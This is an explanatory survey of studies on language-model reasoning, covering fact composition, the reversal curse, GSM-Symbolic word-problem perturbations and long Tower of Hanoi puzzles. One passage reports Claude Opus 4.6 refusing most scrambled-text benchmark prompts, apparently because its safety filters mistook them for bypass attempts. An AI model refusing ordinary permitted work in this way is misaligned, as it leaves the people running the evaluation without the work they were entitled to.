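Wang and colleagues looked inside the network for the reason. After the long training, the lower layers found Barack's wife and the upper layers found her birth year. This requires a second copy of the facts about Michelle in the upper layers. Training puts a fact there only if it has served as the second half of some joined fact, because otherwise the copy wouldn't improve any prediction. More data of the same kind didn't change this, but a larger share of joined facts made the network generalize sooner. With 18 joined facts for each single fact, it reached 96.7% accuracy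 on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* that their transformer learned to join two facts when the first had appeared only on its own in training, as long as the second had appeared in other joined facts. If the second had appeared only on its own, the model failed. This would explain the Scala result. The fact about Nadia's favourite language was new to Llama, but ordinary text probably contains many sentences that refer to Scala indirectly and then say something about it.

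The same study fixed the failure by running the data through the same layers twice, so that the second lookup could use the facts already stored for the first. The looped network generalized to all four combinations of practised and unpractised facts. Because next-token prediction stayed the same throughout, the cause here appears to be the transformer's one-way design together with the training data. Sharing layers may not always be enough. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that long training of transformers with shared layers did not necessarily produce a method that carried over to new facts.

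### Joining real facts without written steps

Commercial models have become much better at joining facts without writing out the intermediate steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tests models with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. (Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon.) The questions combine unrelated facts, so the answers are unlikely to appear in training text. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. On three-step questions they scored 3.9% and 34%, and on four-step questions every model scored at or near chance.

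Some of Gemini's success depended on adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which gave the network more positions to compute in but no more information. Without these numbers, it scored 46% on two steps and 18% on three. Because Gemini's reasoning mode can't be turned off, the test used a workaround and counted any answer that came back with visible reasoning as wrong. The scores would be too high if some reasoning stayed hidden.

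A model can know each fact and still fail to combine them. In *Omanic* (2026), a set of multi-step questions, models working without written steps answered only about 60% correctly, even where they had answered every component question correctly on its own.

### Is it logic or memory that fails?

A large study from Google Research supports the view that models often store facts they can't recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that precedes it in the original article, and as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third.

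Rewording the questions did not significantly change the scores, but reversing their direction did. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the article and 74% when the question reversed that order. How well known the fact was had a larger effect. Gemini 3 Pro had stored similar shares of the facts from rarely visited and popular pages (94.5% and 99.5%), but it recalled 63.3% of those from rarely visited pages and 84.6% of those from popular ones.

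With multiple-choice questions, the disadvantage of reversed questions disappeared, and nine of the 13 models did better on them than on direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models learn the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. That doesn't quite follow, because a model can recognize the answer without having stored a link from the club to the band. Asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, a model given "Oasis" as an option can recall where Oasis first played, which is the direction it learned.

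Written reasoning may work in a similar way, by producing candidates that the model can check. It reduced GPT-5's gap between the two directions from nine points to two. Calderon and colleagues argue that it mainly helps models recall facts they have stored. With it, reasoning models got right 40% to 65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored.

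On this evidence, the reversal curse is mostly a failure of memory. GPT-3 could reverse a sentence in its prompt, and GPT-5 can usually find a reversed fact if it has room to search. We can still fairly fault the training for storing a fact without its obvious consequence. People also recall sequences less well backwards, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human case as extreme as GPT-3's.

Failures to join facts are harder to classify. Claude Opus 4.5 followed chains of two and three steps perfectly when the prompt repeated the question and contained tables of all the facts, which again points to memory. But *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that smaller models have trouble even when the prompt contains the facts. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said which other people were born in the same years, and asked when one of those others was born. Transformers with eight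 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They lost most of that advantage when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text. These models had nothing to recall, so they failed at inference.

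## School word problems with changed numbers and irrelevant sentences

A school word problem contains everything the solver needs apart from arithmetic and a little common sense, so failures don't come from poor recall of facts. The best-known collection is GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K), released in 2021 with 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems. They require only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Early work on chain-of-thought prompting reported some of its gains on this test, and by 2024 the best models solved about 95% of it. But the problems and answers are public, so a model may have seen them in training. A high score could come from reasoning, from memory or from recognising a familiar type of problem.

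### One problem, fifty versions

To find out which, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of the test problems into templates. Most of the group worked at Apple. One of the original problems goes roughly like this. Someone has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, buys some bouncy balls, and now has 62 toys. The number of balls is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14. As a template, it becomes:

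> [Name] has x building blocks, y stuffed animals and z stacking rings. After buying some bouncy balls, [Name] has t toys. How many balls did [Name] buy?

A program fills in a name and draws the numbers from fixed ranges, keeping only combinations that make sense. The answer is always t − (x + y + z), so with 64 blocks, 27 animals, 45 rings and 271 toys in all, it is 135.

The researchers generated 50 versions of each of 100 problems, making 50 tests of 100 questions. They ran 25 models on these tests, with eight solved examples in the prompt, and had the models write out their steps. Every version of a problem needs the same operations, yet scores varied from test to test. The best and worst scores differed by more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Most models also averaged lower than on the 100 original problems. Changing only the names had little effect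 on average accuracy, while changing the numbers lowered it more.

They also made the problems longer by adding clauses. In one problem, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. An extra clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. A second extra clause takes 25% off any bill above $10, which brings the cost down to $18. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models. Its last column is for problems with an irrelevant sentence.

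| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9B (instruct) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8B (instruct) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

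Mirzadeh and colleagues found that accuracy fell faster as they added clauses, and took this as a sign that the models were not reasoning formally. If errors compounded at a constant rate, each equal addition would preserve the same share of the correct answers. Gemma2-9B instead kept 86% of its accuracy after the first extra clause and 61% of the remainder after the second. But the additions aren't equal. In the phone problem, the second clause introduces a new kind of condition, a discount that depends on the total. And o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost no accuracy from either clause.

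### Five small kiwis

Most models lost far more accuracy when the researchers inserted an irrelevant sentence. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

Phi-3-mini had the largest drop, more than 65 points. The drop for o1-preview was much smaller, but it still made some basic errors. One problem gave the prices of some school supplies and asked how much Liam should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The model took 10% off the current prices and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

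Solved examples in the prompt often didn't help. Some models received eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant sentence, so they only had to repeat the calculation with new numbers. Several did no better, although some otherwise weaker models improved a lot. Eight solved examples that contained irrelevant sentences of their own didn't help Llama3-8B either.

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 could not reason logically and instead "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data". They suspected that school problems in the training data contain only the information needed to solve them, which would teach a model to turn every statement into an operation. This shortcut would cause no errors on ordinary school problems.

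The conclusion rested on the spread in scores between versions, the lower average on new versions, and the effects of extra clauses and irrelevant sentences. Later work has treated these four findings very differently.

### Memory, chance and larger numbers

A lower average on new versions could mean that a model had memorised some of the originals. Its original score would then be too high, and its score on the new versions would be a fair measure of its ability. In that case, Gemma2-9B's 79% would hardly show that it can't solve word problems. The small effect of changed names fits this explanation, because a memorised answer stays correct when only the names change. In 2024, another group tested for memorisation with GSM1k, a set of new problems written to match GSM8K in style and difficulty, and attributed part of the models' lower accuracy on it to memorisation.

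Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov checked how much of the result could be chance in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025). If a model answers each of N questions correctly with probability p, independently of the others, the standard deviation of its number of correct answers is

√(N × p × (1 − p))

For Gemma2-9B, with N = 100 and p = 0.79, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 4.1. The actual standard deviation over the 50 tests was 3.0, so the scores varied less than independent chance would produce, probably because a given model usually solves some templates and usually fails others. The spread widened as extra clauses lowered accuracy toward 50%, as the formula also predicts.

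Most of the drops from the originals could also be due to chance, because there were only 100 originals. A score of 87 out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy of 79% to 92%, and Gemma2-9B averaged 79.1% on the new versions. Testing each model separately, Ivanova and the others found no significant difference for 21 of the 25. Three did significantly worse on the new versions, and one, the base version of Llama3-8B, did better. A comparison across model families gave weak evidence of a general decline. Irrelevant sentences, however, significantly lowered every model's accuracy.

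In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the declines are not significant on these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. Their example is a pupil who can solve every primary-school problem and no secondary-school ones. On a test with ten of each, this pupil scores exactly ten every time, unlike someone tossing a coin for each question. Similarly, they argue, anyone who truly understands a problem will solve it again when only the names change, which Gemma2-9B sometimes failed to do.

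This is a fair complaint about reliability, but it doesn't show that the model matches patterns instead of reasoning, because a system that reasons but sometimes makes mistakes would fail the same standard. People make mistakes too, though Mirzadeh and colleagues think they would do so very rarely on sums this simple.

The new versions also contained larger numbers. In the published toy template, the total ranges from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200, so the template can't generate the original problem, with its 62 toys and 14 balls. Ivanova and the others measured how often two small models made mistakes in addition, and used this to estimate the effect of more realistic ranges. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimated chance of getting all three operations right rose from 82.1% to 86.6%, a gain of 4.5 points, which is close to the model's 5.9-point decline on the whole test. But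 the gain for Llama3-8B was less than one point, and the estimate covers only one template.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, examined the effect of larger numbers across all the templates. They re-ran 20 open-weight models and measured the size of the numbers n in each problem by adding up their logarithms:

γ = sum of log₁₀ n

The original toy problem has a γ of about 5.1, and the version with 271 toys has 7.3. Even before correcting for multiple tests, only 8 of the 20 models had significantly different accuracy on the originals and the new versions. Taking γ into account removed the significance in half of those cases. For five of the eight, the difference also stopped being significant in all four alternative prompt formats, one of which simply reworded the solved examples. Losing significance doesn't prove that an effect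 is zero, particularly with 100 original problems, but an effect that depends on the wording of the examples is a poor basis for a general claim about reasoning.

When accuracy falls on the new versions, arithmetic slips alone probably don't explain the whole decline. Mirzadeh and colleagues extracted the individual calculations from Gemma2-9B's written solutions and found that 98.9% were right on the original problems and 98.3% on the new versions. Over four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by about 2 points, but Gemma2-9B's average fell by 8. Długosz and colleagues cite a study in which larger numbers also often led models to set up the calculation wrongly.

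### Letting the model run code

If arithmetic were the main difficulty, a model should do better when it writes a short program and lets the computer calculate. Kutakh (2026) tested this in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs of original and changed problems. The model either wrote out its steps in words, wrote one Python program for the whole problem, or wrote and ran code one step at a time.

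| Method | Original problems (%) | Changed problems (%) | Right before the change, wrong after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in words | 97.9 | 96.6 | 1.8 |
| One program | 97.2 | 95.5 | 3.1 |
| Code step by step | 96.4 | 95.0 | 2.5 |

Code didn't help, and the differences between the methods were not significant. Accuracy fell only slightly with all three, much less than it did for many models from 2024. Kutakh cites earlier work with very large numbers, where accuracy fell by about 14% with code and 70% without it. Haiku 4.5 can do school arithmetic without code, so code has few errors to correct.

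In the remaining errors, the model misread the problem, and the program correctly calculated the answer to the misread version. In one problem, Mike writes to three pen pals, sends each of them two five-page letters a week, and takes six minutes a page, so he spends three hours a week writing. When coding step by step, the model answered six hours all eight times, apparently because it also counted the letters Mike receives. With the other two methods, it was right every time.

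At least one of the problems is also ambiguous. Allan buys 60 cannolis and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis", which could refer to the cannolis he just bought or to all the ones he now owns. Both code methods failed on 9 of 11 changed versions of this problem, and written steps failed on 2. Kutakh attributes the difference to the rigidity of code, but some of these failures may come from reasonable readings of the problem.

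### When an irrelevant sentence might matter

The drops in accuracy caused by the added sentences are much too large to be due to chance or arithmetic errors. They are evidence of poor reasoning only if those sentences were irrelevant, and outsiders can't check this because Apple did not release that part of the test.

The LessWrong post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes an attempt to recreate Apple's test with irrelevant sentences. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a supposedly irrelevant sentence for each of 1,000 problems, and 945 were usable. With these sentences, the drop in accuracy closely matched the one Apple had reported. GPT-5.5 then judged which sentences were truly irrelevant and kept only 117. On those problems, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost between 0 and 2 percentage points of accuracy, which was not statistically significant.

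In one of the rejected sentences, three of a player's baskets turned out to be worth two points instead of three, so a careful reader would change the total. The sentences that passed included a discount for buying 50 or more of an item, in a problem where the customer buys fewer, and a remark that some of the boys in a group are brothers of some of the girls.

This seriously weakens Apple's conclusion, but a language model did the filtering and may have removed the sentences that tend to confuse language models. When Claude Opus was the judge instead, it kept 36% of the sentences rather than 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero, so the result doesn't depend on one judge. With only 117 problems, though, the test could miss a real drop of a few points.

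The post also defends the models' original mistakes, arguing that nobody would mention that some of the fruit is small unless it should be left out. This is somewhat plausible, because pupils learn to expect the details in a school problem to be relevant. It is less convincing for the kiwis, since small ones still count as kiwis, and it doesn't excuse o1-preview's answer about inflation.

Some models still fail when people choose the irrelevant sentences. For *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026), the researchers had a language model propose three sentences for each template, selected by hand one that didn't affect the answer, and checked a sample of the finished problems. When the models wrote out their steps, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 95.0% to 78.0%, and Gemma-2-9B's fell from 85.9% to 55.6%.

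Replacing the misleading sentence with a neutral one of similar length and no digits left Llama's accuracy at 94.1%, so the extra length hardly mattered. A neutral sentence of similar length with the same numbers as the misleading one lowered accuracy to 89.8%. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from sentences whose content seemed to call for an operation. These are older open models, so the result is compatible with the forum post's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 ignores such sentences when they are clearly irrelevant.

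### Where the sentence does its damage

Qu and Gomes then looked inside Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, to find out where it goes wrong. They divided solving a word problem into four stages. In one GSM8K problem, for example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, of which she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each.

1. Schema abstraction, up to layer 22. The names and the story drop out, leaving a quantity x, two amounts y and z taken from it, and a price u.
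2. Operation planning, up to layer 36. The network settles on the operations, (x − y − z) × u.
3. Operand binding, up to layer 40. The numbers go in: (16 − 3 − 4) × 2.
4. Computation, up to layer 80. The result is 18.

Linear probes found evidence of three of these stages. They could detect names such as "Janet" in the network's internal state before layer 22 but not after it, and the numbers from the problem appeared at layer 40. The final answer became readable only in the later layers. A plan is harder to probe for because the same solution can take several equivalent forms.

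To locate the planning stage and the effect of a misleading sentence on it, the researchers chose problems that Llama solved with a neutral sentence but failed with a misleading one. While Llama processed the misleading version, they replaced its internal states for the problem text with those from the neutral version. Replacing the states at layers up to 22 fully restored the probability of the correct answer, but by layer 36 the replacement had almost no effect. The misleading sentence therefore caused the error between those layers, while the network was choosing its operations.

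Attention heads are the units that bring in information from other parts of the text. Qu and Gomes identified 134 heads within these layers that worked against the wrong plan. Doubling the output of these heads corrected 51% of the failures, compared with 19% for a similar number of random heads outside these layers. But doubling the output of another 163 heads, which had seemed to favour the wrong plan, also corrected 33%, so the heads don't divide neatly into helpful and harmful ones.

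With all 297 heads switched off, Llama solved only 2% of the problems it had previously solved, and 91% of the resulting errors that the researchers examined were planning errors. One problem says that a fog bank takes 398 minutes to cover 3 miles and asks how long it takes to cover 42. The altered model correctly calculated the time per mile but never multiplied it by 42, and answered 398. With 297 random heads switched off instead, Llama still solved 98% of the problems.

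Qu and Gomes conclude that an irrelevant sentence corrupts one stage of an otherwise orderly process. This counts against the idea that the model only follows surface wording, because the wording is largely gone before planning begins. It is still unclear how the network chooses its operations. It could recognise a familiar type of problem, which is close to what Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed.

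### Impossible premises and scrambled text

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) expanded the same 100 problems into 4,473 tests, most of them with five levels of severity. The changes included paraphrases, spelling mistakes, irrelevant sentences and contradictory instructions. Of four models, only GPT-4o-mini fell below 80% of its normal accuracy because of irrelevant sentences, at the mildest level. They hardly affected the reasoning model o4-mini at any level. As in the forum post's test, a language model had first confirmed that the sentences were irrelevant.

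All four models recognised 92% to 95% of the questions that left out essential information, but they did worse when a problem had no answer because its premise was impossible. The small open model phi4-mini recognised 47% of the impossible premises, while o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini recognised only 7% to 8% and usually did the arithmetic and gave a number for the rest. The prompt asked for a final number, which may have encouraged them to calculate one. Still, calculating from an impossible premise looks much like the habit of turning every statement into an operation, and the stronger model did no better here than the weaker ones.

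Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, tested newer models on harder problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They scrambled the text in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or mixing two problems together letter by letter. The mathematics stayed the same, and the prompt explained how to recover the original text where necessary. On average, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B, two open-weight reasoning models.

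Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but it refused most of the prompts that involved rearranging symbols, so this figure isn't evidence of weak reasoning. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to bypass its restrictions.

The open models' losses are also hard to interpret, since a model can fail to unscramble a problem it could easily solve. Even Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Answers that reached 32,000 tokens also counted as wrong, and unscrambling uses up some of those tokens.

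Golikov and colleagues removed this complication by putting several ordinary problems in one prompt and scoring only the last. All the open models they tested, which had 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, solved that problem less often than when it was given alone. In the models they examined internally, the middle and later layers still directed 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems and solutions during work on the last one, so a model's own finished work can apparently distract it too.

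## Tower of Hanoi and other puzzles with long solutions

School word problems take only a few steps, so a model that averages one mistake per thousand steps will solve nearly all of them. The same model would usually fail on a problem with a thousand steps. The Tower of Hanoi is a popular test of how models handle long problems because each move is easy but the solutions are very long.

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, with n disks stacked on the first in order of size, the largest at the bottom. You have to move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move ten disks, you move the top nine to the middle peg, then the largest disk to the third peg, then the nine on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 1,023 for ten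 and over a million for twenty.

### How small errors add up

Suppose each move has the same chance ε of being wrong. The first move is right with probability 1 − ε, the first two are both right with probability (1 − ε)², and a solution of L moves is right throughout with probability

(1 − ε)ᴸ

The table gives this probability as a percentage for three levels of accuracy per move.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
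|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73.2 | 96.9 | 99.7 |
| 8 | 255 | 7.7 | 77.5 | 97.5 |
| 10 | 1,023 | below 0.1 | 35.9 | 90.3 |
| 12 | 4,095 | below 0.1 | 1.7 | 66.4 |

For even odds on ten disks, a model needs to get about 99.93% of moves right.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for task length instead. A model with accuracy p per step keeps a success rate of at least s for about ln(s) / ln(p) steps. For a success rate of 50%, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. The two models would score almost the same on a one-step test, but the second can handle tasks ten times as long. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, drew a pessimistic conclusion from similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

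The formula assumes that the chance of an error is the same at every step as long as all earlier steps are correct, and that no error is ever undone (*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, 2026). What happens after the first mistake doesn't matter, because the answer is already wrong.

Each assumption can fail. Some steps may be harder than others, or errors may become more frequent as the text gets longer, so extrapolating from short puzzles would overestimate accuracy on long ones. Errors may also cluster. A model that misreads the rules in half its attempts and plays perfectly in the rest will solve half of all puzzles, however long they are. A model may also correct earlier mistakes. Compounding error also differs from the lost supervision in the star graphs, where models chose the wrong arm at the first step and then followed it almost perfectly.

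Next-token prediction can have a very low error rate, as a demonstration with the 15-puzzle shows. In this puzzle, you slide numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small model on a million solutions written as sequences of moves, and it failed on only two of 3,000 new random boards. One of its solutions took 88 moves. If that length is typical, the model made fewer than one mistake in 100,000 moves.

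The same model failed on a board one move from the solution and on a board that was already solved. It gave its first wrong move on each board a probability of over 97%. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training data probably contained no such boards. This model's failures therefore come from its training data, not from the length of the solution.

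### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known study of long puzzles, Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), tested models on four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi and another was Blocks World, in which the model restacks lettered blocks. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

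The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on to the same model with reasoning turned off, and DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and any legal route to the goal counted as a solution, even if it was longer than necessary.

On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to about zero. The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of tokens left. This drop in length was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini.

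Adding the solution algorithm to the prompt didn't help. On both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising, since carrying out a known method should be much easier than finding one.

For Checker Jumping, though, the supplied algorithm hardly counts as a known solution. It tries every legal move of every checker and backtracks from dead ends, a search that may take far more steps than the solution itself. The Hanoi algorithm determines every move, but models had very likely seen it many times in training, so repeating it in the prompt may have added no new information.

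Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi falls faster than the simple formula predicts. Claude with reasoning was nearly perfect on five disks and close to zero on eight. If it solved 95% of five-disk puzzles, a constant error rate per move would predict about 66% for eight disks. On eight disks, it made its first mistake around move 50, well beyond the 31 moves needed to solve a five-disk puzzle. So either its error rate rose as the solution went on, or it approached large puzzles differently.

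The same model failed on River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and typically went wrong at the fourth move, so length can't explain this failure either. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few examples of this puzzle beyond the smallest sizes. This is a version of the association argument, but they could not test it without access to the training data.

### Output limits and impossible crossings

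In the most widely discussed reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that the apparent failures came from the design of the test. The AI model Claude Opus wrote most of the paper.

The strongest objection concerned River Crossing. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, but the original study included such cases, and its scoring program counted every attempt at them as a failure.

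Lawsen also argued that models stop early because the full list of moves is so long. In one replication, a model described the pattern and then wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A move takes about 10 tokens, so eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens and ten disks about 10,000. A limit of 64,000 tokens becomes a problem only at 12 or 13 disks, and Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes much earlier. The first version of Lawsen's reply had put the limit far too low. Lawsen's remaining claim is that models misjudge how much they can write. This may be true of some attempts, but it can't explain wrong moves near the start.

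Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of a list of its 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise figure. This is good evidence that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry it out, because the program is a few lines long and appears in many textbooks.

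In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the crossings with six or more pairs, but kept their main conclusion. They point out that with ten disks, the first mistake usually came within about 100 moves, long before the models reached any output limit. They deliberately did not let the models answer with programs, much as a teacher testing whether students can integrate by hand bans software from the exam.

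They also reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always chose its most probable token, to check whether random sampling caused the mistakes. Its success rate at eight disks fell from 18.2% to zero. This rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause, but not compounding error, because a model's most probable token can also be wrong.

Replications supported the critics' account of River Crossing and Apple's account of the Tower of Hanoi. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable crossings. The model reliably got 100 pairs across with a four-person boat, which takes about 200 trips. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

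The large crossing is easy because one routine solves it: two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and nobody is separated from their agent. With a three-seat boat, most sequences of trips end in a forbidden combination. Gemini also had little trouble with the two-seat boat that Shojaee and colleagues had used for three pairs. Their remaining River Crossing result therefore seems to apply to particular models rather than to reasoning models in general.

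Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model that took turns and shared a memory did worse, struggling from four disks onward and often moving disks back and forth endlessly.

Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 a tool that moved one disk, blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. The models no longer had to remember where the disks were, but they collapsed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They returned to earlier positions and repeated the same moves from there. Su and colleagues ran each puzzle only once, so the exact sizes at which the models collapsed are unreliable, but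 the loops suggest that losing track of the disks wasn't the only problem.

### Adding numbers for a hundred turns

A model that fails on the Tower of Hanoi may have chosen a bad plan or carried out a good one badly. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the model receives "alarm" (88), then "coach" (−31), then "doubt" (−64), the correct answers are 88, 57 and −7.

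Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time. But when they had to answer without writing out steps, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce that result, so its accuracy must have fallen after the first turn. The models had almost no trouble when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them, but they struggled to keep track of the total while doing both.

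To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. If length alone caused the drop, the share of wrong answers shouldn't matter. With an entirely correct history, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy fell as the number of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models handled long histories better but were just as susceptible to errors in them.

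Self-conditioning has the clearest link to next-token training among the causes of failure on long tasks. A text that already has many wrong sums will probably have more, so a good predictor of text should sometimes produce one. Teacher forcing may add to the problem because it doesn't train a model to continue from its own mistakes. But self-conditioning can't lower the chance of a flawless run, since it starts only after the first error. It matters when an early mistake would otherwise be harmless or easy to repair.

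This is true of most AI agents, which can usually undo a bad step. Sinha and colleagues examined failed runs on more realistic tasks and judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores, resembled self-conditioning. They caution that it is often debatable which steps were wrong.

Reasoning models didn't show the effect. With reasoning turned on, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Reinforcement learning may have shifted them from continuing a text towards getting the answer right. Alternatively, they may have worked out each turn from scratch. This is plausible because their written reasoning didn't mention their earlier answers, and because deleting most of the history also helped models without reasoning. Asking models to check their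 earlier totals gave mixed results, partly because the checks used up space and contained mistakes.

The researchers then gave the models all the words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written steps, no model managed more than six words. With reasoning, the limit was 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. By the formula, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps, a rate that would solve ten disks 90% of the time. The comparison is loose, because a model can add a list in any order but has to make the Hanoi moves one after another.

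In October 2026, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* reported a related weakness in the same Qwen3 models. Inserting blocks of text into a long task harmed the models' ability to update a counter at every step much more than their handling of the individual items.

### A million moves without a mistake

If errors compound because nobody catches them, checking every step should keep them from building up. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system called MAKER on this principle and gave it the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*.

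MAKER asks the model for only one move at a time. Each prompt contains a strategy, the current position and the previous move, but no other history. A standard strategy for an even number of disks alternates between two kinds of move. The first moves the smallest disk one peg to the right, or back to the first peg if it is on the last. The second is the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The model returns its move and the new position, and an ordinary program puts that position into the next prompt.

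The system asks for each move several times and accepts the first answer that leads every other by k votes. If a single attempt is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote chooses correctly with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

Suppose p is 99.9%. Without voting, the chance of a million correct moves is practically zero. Requiring a lead of two votes raises it to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per move.

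Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model without reasoning training, and required a lead of three votes. The model completed all the moves without an error. Its error rate per move hardly changed with the number of disks, so large puzzles don't contain harder moves. This suggests that models failed in the earlier tests because they had to make many moves in one continuous text.

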